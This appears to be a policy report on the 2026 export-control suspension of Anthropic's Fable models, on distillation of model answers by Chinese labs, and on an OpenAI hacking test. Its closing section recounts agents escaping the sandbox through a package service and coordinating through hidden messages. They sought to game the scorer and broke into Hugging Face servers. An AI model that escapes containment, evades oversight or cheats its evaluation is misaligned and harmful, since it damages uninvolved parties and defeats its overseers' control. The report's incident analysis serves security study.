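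Mayer Brown observes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item. To count as "technology", the model has to be information that someone needs to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter does not identify one. Commerce could probably fix this by naming the item or calling the model software.

The fourth depends on an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Lutnick's letter invoked section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Commerce cited this section to restrict every foreign national in the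 world. Egan calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

The order's breadth is partly defensible. People can lie online about where they are, and Anthropic could not check, so an order limited to China and Russia might have stopped very few spies. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless describes the government's case in similar terms in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical questions afterwards. This reasoning supports a short emergency order better than an open-ended one.

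Lutnick also relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. Four House members asked on 18 June whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process that the provision requires (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later told Congress that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the review that licence applications do, and confirmed that this one had not. That answer may be adequate for section 744.22, but it does not explain why Commerce could skip a step the statute requires.

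The second premise is the most doubtful, and whether it holds depends on who is using the model and how.

#### A user in Beijing

If a user in Beijing asks Fable 5, running on a server in Virginia, to check a program for errors, only the prompt and the answer cross the border. The weights, architecture and source code stay on the server, so under BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 Anthropic has exported no software. But if Anthropic copied the weights to a server in Tokyo to give customers in Asia faster service, it would be exporting software even if no one used the model there.

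Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The firm and Rozenshtein also point to the Remote Access Security Act, because Congress would have little reason to consider giving BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. This is only modest evidence, since legislators sometimes write a law to settle a dispute about a power an agency already has.

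#### A foreign national in California

If a graduate student from India asks the same question in Berkeley, nothing leaves the country, so only the deemed-export rule can apply. Under BIS's 2016 definition, Anthropic must actually reveal technology or source code to the student; potential access is not enough. The student sees an answer about a program, which reveals very little about how Fable works.

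The rule also excludes object code, so giving the student a complete working copy of an ordinary program would not be a deemed export. It would be strange if the rule were stricter about letting the student use a program without a copy. *Harvard Law Review* concludes that if access is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States.

#### A foreign employee who opens the weights file

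Commerce's case is strongest when an Anthropic engineer from France opens the weights file in San Francisco. An engineer with both the file and the architecture could take the whole working model elsewhere. According to *Harvard Law Review*, access to the weights is probably a release of technology, and Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself".

Anthropic could still argue that a weights file looks more like object code than source code, since it is a list of numbers that a machine can use but a person cannot read. The comparison isn't exact, because engineers can adapt a model or learn from its weights in ways that object code seldom allows. An engineer who has permission to open the file but never does has only potential access, and one who just types prompts into a company chat window is in the same position as the student in Berkeley.

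#### Published software

The EAR do not cover published software, and *Harvard Law Review* suggests that Anthropic might have used this exemption because Fable was widely available. This defence is weaker than the others because software counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Anthropic let the public use Fable but did not let anyone have a copy, and it gave Mythos only to selected partners.

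The defence works better as a reply to the government's own theory. If answering a prompt releases the model, then Anthropic had released Fable to a huge number of people by 12 June, which looks a lot like publishing it. Commerce would have to explain why using the model counts as receiving it under one rule but not the other.

#### Copying a model through its answers

Commerce could reply that users do receive part of the model, because a competitor can train a copy on its answers. *Harvard Law Review* predicts that the government will make this argument, since Anthropic has complained about Chinese laboratories doing this. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, and BIS still does not treat a release of object code as a release of source code.

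The argument is also weak because copying a model this way takes a massive number of answers, and a single one is nearly useless. The risk of copying could justify limiting how much one customer can ask, or acting against suspicious accounts, but it does little to justify requiring a licence for the student's question about a bug.

### When the answer itself is the export

Commerce could have argued instead that the export was the model's answer, not the model itself. Rozenshtein points out that the EAR define technology as information someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, and the regulations cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable explains to the user in Beijing how to build such a tool, the explanation may be controlled technology, and Anthropic has certainly sent it to Beijing. The objection that no weights or code left the server would then be irrelevant.

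Before the order, Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* had argued that export controls can apply to what models write. The legal definitions depend on what the information is about, regardless of whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, tested this with an expert on the separate controls on arms. It asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapons and military equipment. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled technical data. The testers used plain questions and no jailbreaks, but they did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct.

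The article argues that the developer is the exporter because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to install. This is compatible with BIS's 2009 view that a cloud provider does not export its customers' results. The provider in 2009 rented out a machine on which customers ran their own programs, whereas Anthropic supplies the program that writes the answer. Civil violations carry strict liability, so a developer could be responsible even if a user tricked the model.

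The exemption for published information would not cover every answer a model gives. A model can combine scattered public facts into instructions that nobody has published, and it sends each answer to one person rather than publishing it. But much of what models write repeats public information, so somebody would have to assess each case.

That makes the theory very hard to apply. An expert may need hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, and the result depends on the reader's nationality and location. According to the article, the same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be prohibited for a Russian in Russia. Anthropic would therefore face the difficulty of checking nationality with every answer. A developer that refused all questions about controlled subjects would make its model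 much less useful in fields such as aerospace and advanced manufacturing.

For research staff, the article recommends the technology control plans that universities and defence companies already use. These combine screening, training and records of who has used what. They are more practical for employees, whose nationalities a company knows, than for the public.

*Harvard Law Review* doubts that the theory can justify the June order. Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help build. Also, answers that a model has not yet written are only potential technology. These seem to be good objections. The theory gives Commerce a plausible claim over some answers and a reason to demand better filters, but most of what people ask Fable has nothing to do with a controlled item. Rozenshtein says that to block all foreign use on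 this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which is the factual question the two sides disagreed about.

### No court ruling

One customer sued the US government over the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes the plaintiff as a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and has Canadian developers working from Canada. In its complaint, filed on 23 June, Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and asked the court to cancel it.

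Legion dropped the case after it regained access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether access to a model is an export. A future order this short could escape review in the same way, because a court case takes longer than 18 days.

Kessler made clear in July that BIS might use the power again. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before release. That order expressly does not create a licensing requirement. Asked what would happen if a developer chose not to take part, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the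 June letter had in effect created the compulsory approval that the executive order disclaimed, and Kessler's remark supports this reading. Anthropic says it had worked with the government for weeks before the launch, which suggests that taking part does not reliably protect a developer either.

On 3 August five senators asked the administration for public criteria, an appeal process, and a statement of whether it would again use export controls against foreign nationals in the United States. They warned that customers who fear a sudden shutdown may choose Chinese models, and noted that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the suspension (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Investors apparently expected the laboratory to gain, but the rise does not show that customers switched.

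Commerce had other legal options, but none clearly fit. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control on all models above some technical threshold. Developers would then know the rules in advance, and no company could complain that BIS had singled it out. But putting a model on a list would not settle whether using it is an export. Sanctions law can cover services, and the sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But sanctions law also protects "informational materials", and Legion had argued that this protection covered Fable.

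### Sorting users by nationality, request or organisation

Before the order, Anthropic was already controlling access through access tiers, in which a developer offers the same model to different users with different safeguards. Fable and Mythos were two such tiers.

Anthropic screened requests to Fable with classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine each conversation and block requests that look like harmful cybersecurity work. It set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would usually expose only harmless material. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study attacks. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags ordinary debugging more often.

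Anthropic checked who was asking to use Mythos. OpenAI did something similar on 26 June, when it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had asked for the limited release.

| Control | What the provider checks | Harmful users it may miss | Harmless users it may block |
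|---|---|---|---|
| The June order | Nationality | An American criminal | A Canadian who writes legal software |
| Safeguarded general release | Each request | Someone with a good jailbreak | A programmer fixing a bug |
| Vetted access | The organisation | An insider at an approved company | A small security firm that nobody has vetted |

Nationality is the least useful of these criteria against cybercrime, since Americans commit it too. It is more relevant to espionage, but a foreign intelligence service can get false papers or work through an American company more easily than a student can. Classifiers address the danger more directly because they respond to the request, but somebody will eventually get past them. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

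A provider that relies on classifiers therefore needs a way to decide how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has proposed a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak's score depends on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would not by itself have prevented the dispute in June, because the government might have scored the same jailbreak differently, but it would have given the two sides something specific to disagree about.

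Vetting depends on the judgement of whoever does it. Semafor reports that American officials were concerned about partners Anthropic had given access to Mythos, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that they considered too close to China. Government vetting can also disadvantage allies. The June order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models, and the organisations approved on 26 June were American. When Fable became publicly available again, Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over which of its foreign partners could regain access to Mythos.

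## Guarded weights and copied answers

The June order's legal basis was strongest for its restrictions on the weights of Fable and Mythos and weakest for those on their answers. Developers guard the weights but sell the answers to millions of customers. A competitor that cannot steal the weights can instead train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale.

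### How developers guard weights

The usual standard for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
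| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies when the theft is a top priority |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, lists 38 distinct methods of attack. An amateur may try a leaked password, while a state can also bribe an engineer or tamper with a server before it arrives.

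The first precautions reduce the number of targets. Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems and letting fewer people read them. Employees who only need to use the model can send it prompts, as customers do. Some developers have been slow to do this. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops.

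Developers publish some of their precautions but rarely a security level, so the FAR.AI speaker had to estimate their levels. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people had to authorise any access to the weights of its strongest model, and that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding them. Developers probably cannot reach SL5 yet. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026, and it assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

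Guarding the weights file also doesn't protect the developer's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that training methods are scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and that an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

### The export control on weights

In January 2025 the US government created an export control specifically for weights, entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Sending them anywhere would have required a licence, which BIS would by default have refused for companies headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed partners. Companies from the listed places could have received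 weights under an exception, but only if they stored them in a facility that met US security standards.

The entry did not apply to published weights or to closed models weaker than the best published one. The control would therefore have loosened whenever someone published a stronger model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the entry for model weights. It abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and repealed it in November 2026. In the meantime, as *Harvard Law Review* notes, Commerce could not rely on a list entry for weights when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. Even in force, the entry would have covered the file of weights without settling whether a model's answer is an export.

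### Why a cap on outgoing data does not stop copying

Limiting how fast data can leave a server makes use of the one respect in which a weights file resembles a heavy object, its size. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up

10¹² × 1 byte = 1 terabyte.

Answers are much smaller. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a token takes about four bytes to store. Ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to

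10⁷ × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 40 gigabytes,

which is a twenty-fifth of the size of the weights.

Suppose a group of servers writes a million such answers an hour. It has to send 4 gigabytes an hour to its customers, so its operator might set the cap at 5. A thief who used all the spare capacity would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to remove the terabyte, and the security team would have that long to notice. The thief could shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, but the theft would still take weeks.

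The answers a competitor buys are part of the 4 gigabytes that the cap has to let through. If the competitor sent 5% of all requests, it would collect its ten million answers in 200 hours, or just over eight days, and total traffic would look normal. The operator could prevent this by lowering the cap, but that would also block answers to honest customers.

The cap fails mainly because Anthropic sells answers, so its servers send them out, whereas weights have no ordinary reason to leave. The difference in size matters less. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, estimates that two Chinese companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. At four bytes each, that is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes, about as much data as the trillion-parameter model.

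### How distillation works

The original form of distillation, from 2015, trained a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigned to each possible next word. Interconnects explains that hosted models do not give customers the information this requires, so companies now train on the text the teacher writes. They collect questions in an area where the student is weak, send them to the teacher, throw out the poor answers, and train the student to predict the rest. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts.

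Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from Alibaba. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes this and similar projects based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

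Distillation is not illegal in itself, and AI developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from "adversarial" distillation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of the models' answers to build competing models.

### The accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic attributed the accounts to the laboratories through network addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect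 nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation. It told two senators in a letter, reported by Euronext (2026), that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Outsiders cannot check these numbers because only Anthropic has the logs.

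The US government made its own accusations. In July the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considered blacklisting the company, according to TVB News' *Chinese embassy refutes US claim Moonshot steals from Anthropic model*. The broadest official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's September report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

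Some of the agencies' details are hard to accept as written. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out in January. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but they do not say so.

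Moonshot would also have had little time to train Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, as it is claimed to have done. Because of the June shutdown, the public had been able to use Fable for less than three weeks when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today* that Fable probably had no effect on K3. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a company could collect useful answers in that time, but those answers could have affected only the last stages of K3's training.

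China's Commerce Ministry first replied directly in July. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. In September it called the accusations groundless and distillation a "neutral technical means", and said that US companies had distilled many Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

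The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, but that does not answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic had refused to serve the companies it accuses. The two governments were a little closer in private. AsiaOne reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific promises.

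### How much capability a copier gains

The three US agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, and a US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models have been catching up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, telling Reuters that it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Controlled experiments show that a weak model can learn a great deal from copied reasoning, though more in some subjects than in others. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on worked solutions from three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

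| Training | GSM8K score | MATH score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from Gemini, Claude or GPT | 52–55% | 12–16% |

Worked solutions raised the GSM8K score by about 50 percentage points compared with bare answers, but the MATH score by at most five. Part of the GSM8K gain may come from learning to write out steps at all, since the untrained model scored below 1% on these school problems, which suggests it was not really attempting them. The student model was also far smaller than anything Alibaba or Moonshot trains. A large model that already reasons well has less to learn from basic examples, but might gain more from difficult ones. The experiment does not show which effect is larger.

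Lambert bases this view on experience training open models. The estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens are roughly 7 to 20 times the 20 billion in a comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, and could noticeably improve a model's later training. But researchers have often found that a strong teacher model unexpectedly makes the student model worse, and finding out which answers help takes considerable work. Lambert judges that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made a negligible difference.

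Distillation may also matter less than it used to. Developers now get more of a model's final performance from reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score well. These attempts have to come from the model being trained, so a company cannot buy them from Anthropic. According to Lambert, copied answers are most useful before this stage, especially when a laboratory enters a field where American models are far ahead. The researcher Beren (2026) likewise thinks copied answers are a good starting point but Chinese laboratories would keep progressing without them.

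Evidence also supports the official view. The Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, found a deliberate effort in the Chinese research literature to distil the step-by-step reasoning of leading models. Some of the papers cover ways to avoid detection, and many of their authors are affiliated with the military or the defence industry. The papers establish intent but are weaker evidence of results.

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. A company that copied each new American model would lag by several months, but so would one that read the published research and did its own engineering, so the size of the gap does not show whether Chinese companies are copying.

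The "one factor" view is more convincing on the public evidence. DeepSeek did more than any other Chinese company to create the impression of a narrowing gap, yet it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February, which would be odd if copying Claude were the main cause. DeepSeek may have copied other models more, or avoided detection, and the agencies may have evidence they cannot publish. Just Security notes that outsiders can hardly measure what any one campaign contributed. Even if copying is only one factor among several, it could still be worth months of progress in the skills the larger campaigns targeted, such as coding and the use of software tools.

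#### Chips are still necessary

A copier that buys answers still needs computing power. It has to train the student model, and reinforcement learning requires it to generate huge numbers of attempts on its own chips or on chips it rents abroad. Anthropic therefore argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning is sound.

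Distillation lets a company do more with the chips it has. Claude solves a difficult problem on Anthropic's hardware and the customer keeps the solution, so in this respect selling answers resembles renting out chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was reusing the result of one expensive query. Lambert compares buying answers to buying extra computing power, and considers it far easier to get around a ban on a hosted model than to smuggle tens of thousands of chips.

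### Controls on who can copy

Export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) observed in *Fortune*, so the developers have had to find their own remedies.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Like the headquarters test in the chip rules, this ban excludes customers because of their ownership, so a Chinese-owned software firm in Singapore loses access even if it only wants help with its invoices. The laboratories that Anthropic accuses got access through resellers, which the US agencies call "transfer stations". One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

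Stricter account checks make replacement accounts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters used these routes most often. But students and new companies are the customers most likely to have little paperwork to show.

Detection depends on finding accounts that work together. If spread evenly, the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba case come to about 26 per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send, and each prompt can look harmless. Anthropic looks for the same kind of prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, and for shared payment methods and synchronised timing. The US agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and comparing records between companies. The allowance check could flag a start-up whose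 product has just become popular. Sharing records would expose more honest customers' activity to companies they never dealt with.

Developers can also make each answer less useful for training. Many now show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. As a result, honest users can no longer check how the model reached its answer, and academic researchers lose material they used to study. The protection is also limited. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that small student models trained with the help of summaries performed about as well as those trained on full reasoning, once the researchers added reinforcement learning.

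Another method is to rewrite the visible reasoning so that a student model learns less from it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), this lowered the scores of two small student models. But *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that how successful such methods appear depends on what the tester assumes a copier can do, and a determined company may do more than the tester assumed.

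The agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. For honest users, this is the most troubling remedy, because a hospital or engineering firm suspected by mistake would get worse answers without being told. A customer who loses an account at least knows about it and can appeal.

Together these measures probably make copying slower and more expensive, but they are unlikely to end it while developers sell answers to the public. Lambert thinks fully restricting copying is close to impossible. A developer could keep its best model for its own products and stop selling other companies access to it, but would lose a large part of its business.

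CNAS (2026) wants the government to add restrictions soon because AI may shortly speed up AI research itself, so gains copied now would compound. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should first ask how much distillation contributes to the threat. The present evidence is probably enough to justify measures that mostly inconvenience copiers, but it is too thin to justify secretly degrading answers or checking every customer's ownership.

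### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, and then neither physical controls nor controls on remote access can bring the models back. Anyone with a copy can make another and run it on their own machine, so the developer has no location to guard and no account to close. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer has no technical way to enforce it.

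Companies have practical reasons to publish their models' weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and in the company's own tests it generally scored above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but below Fable. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that giving K3 away would let Moonshot spread it far beyond the company's own limited computers. Open weights also let researchers study a model closely and let customers use it without depending on a company that might cut them off. A supporter quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* argued that without open weights, closed laboratories alone would decide who gets the technology.

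Chip controls still limit the use of published weights, but only slightly. At one byte per parameter, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 chips, and serving many users takes more. Few individuals could afford 35 chips, but that number is less than a twentieth of the 758 at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply.

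Publishing a model's weights also undermines the defences against distillation. Anyone can run the model on their own hardware and collect its answers, and nobody can detect it. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher and that open models may be easier to learn from. Closing every fraudulent Claude account would therefore still leave copiers with good models to learn from. Anthropic worries mainly about safeguards, which it thinks a distilled model is unlikely to keep. If the copier then publishes the weights, anyone can have the capability without the safeguards.

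Since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, a developer that guards its weights perfectly will have most of its model's general abilities to itself for only about four months. Particular skills may take longer to spread, and a publisher of open models can slow their spread by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or testing the model. It has to do so before release, because a later, safer version does not replace the copies people have already downloaded.

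## The July 2026 OpenAI test that reached Hugging Face

Developers usually test a model's dangerous abilities in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop the model from affecting other systems. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models running as agents, which can issue commands and work through many steps on their own. The sandbox was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they reached it and broke into Hugging Face, the leading public library of AI models and datasets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party entirely on their own.

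The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sold to the public, and an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The internal model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI ran both models without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, because these would have hidden what the models could do.

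### What an air gap would have required

To air-gap ExploitGym, OpenAI would have had to put the agents, the programs they attack, the scoring software and every package the agents might install on machines with no link to an outside network. The servers running the models would have to be isolated too, because they generate the agents' commands. Staff would bring in new software and take out results by hand, which would be slow at OpenAI's scale. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments.

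On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described what it had used instead as "a highly isolated environment". The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory fetched packages from public sources and kept copies, so it was connected to the internet.

| | Air gap | OpenAI's environment |
|---|---|---|
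| Direct internet connection | None | None |
| Indirect connection | None | Through the package service |
| How new software gets in | A person carries it in | The package service fetches it |
| Where a flaw in the package service can lead | Other machines inside the gap | The internet |

OpenAI could have chosen a middle option, such as a package store that staff filled in advance and then disconnected. A test that needed a missing package would have had to wait for someone to add it.

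### How the agents got out

Agents had also escaped before July. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that agents in training reached the internet through the package service on 26 May, and that an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access around the same time. In late June, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to the test but decided they did not need to stop it.

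On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the service crashed it. OpenAI's staff investigated the next day, discovered the takeover, and shut the service down. They rebuilt it, blocked the routes they knew about, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

The agents also worked together by using the package service to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. METR counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way by 13 July, and estimates that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

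Many of these agents had tasks that may be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead. Both companies at first thought that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. METR, which read the agents' reasoning, concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

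The agents ran much of the attack from a machine that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that the customer had left a service open that let anyone on the internet run code, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face revised its account to make the same point. OpenAI agrees about the platform but adds that an agent exploited the customer's application to take full control of the rented environment. The attack therefore compromised one customer's environment without breaking Modal's separation between customers.

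From there, the agents used flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets and login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI's investigation found that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the Hugging Face summary reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with this kind of test.

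### When each company found out

Accounts of the incident give different dates, mostly because they count different events.

| Event | Dates given | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | 8 July, or around 9 July | Agents first reached an outside website on 8 July, and one got past the outbound controls by another route on 9 July |
| Attack | 9 to 13 July, or 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face's longer period includes preparation on the machine at Modal |
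| Discovery by OpenAI | 18 or 19 July, or 20 July | Press reports mention signs over the weekend, while OpenAI dates its alert to 19 July and the link to Hugging Face to 20 July |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its internal systems. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved.

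OpenAI's first statement said its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That is true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert concerned later activity and came six days after the attack had ended. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* cites Reuters sources who said OpenAI noticed nothing until after the FBI had been notified. OpenAI's timeline is consistent with this account of the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had known since 5 July that test agents had taken over its package service.

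### Was the test ever isolated?

Arguably, OpenAI had isolated the agents and they were simply good enough to break out. They exploited flaws unknown even to the software's maker, and OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent on 9 July until it found a way around them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) says that, by OpenAI's account, earlier models had met the same weakness in the sandbox and given up. Joshua Saxe, who formerly worked on AI security at Meta, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's kind of testing was "totally normal" and that what had changed was the models' capability.

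The other possibility is that the agents were never isolated, because they could always reach a service connected to the internet. METR notes that the service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, and until July OpenAI had given many of the agents the same login. Saxe also thought OpenAI should probably have air-gapped the test, though he did not know the details of its setup. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test appeared "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". OpenAI's technical report later supported them on the main point, concluding that blocking direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach and exploit shared services that are connected to the internet.

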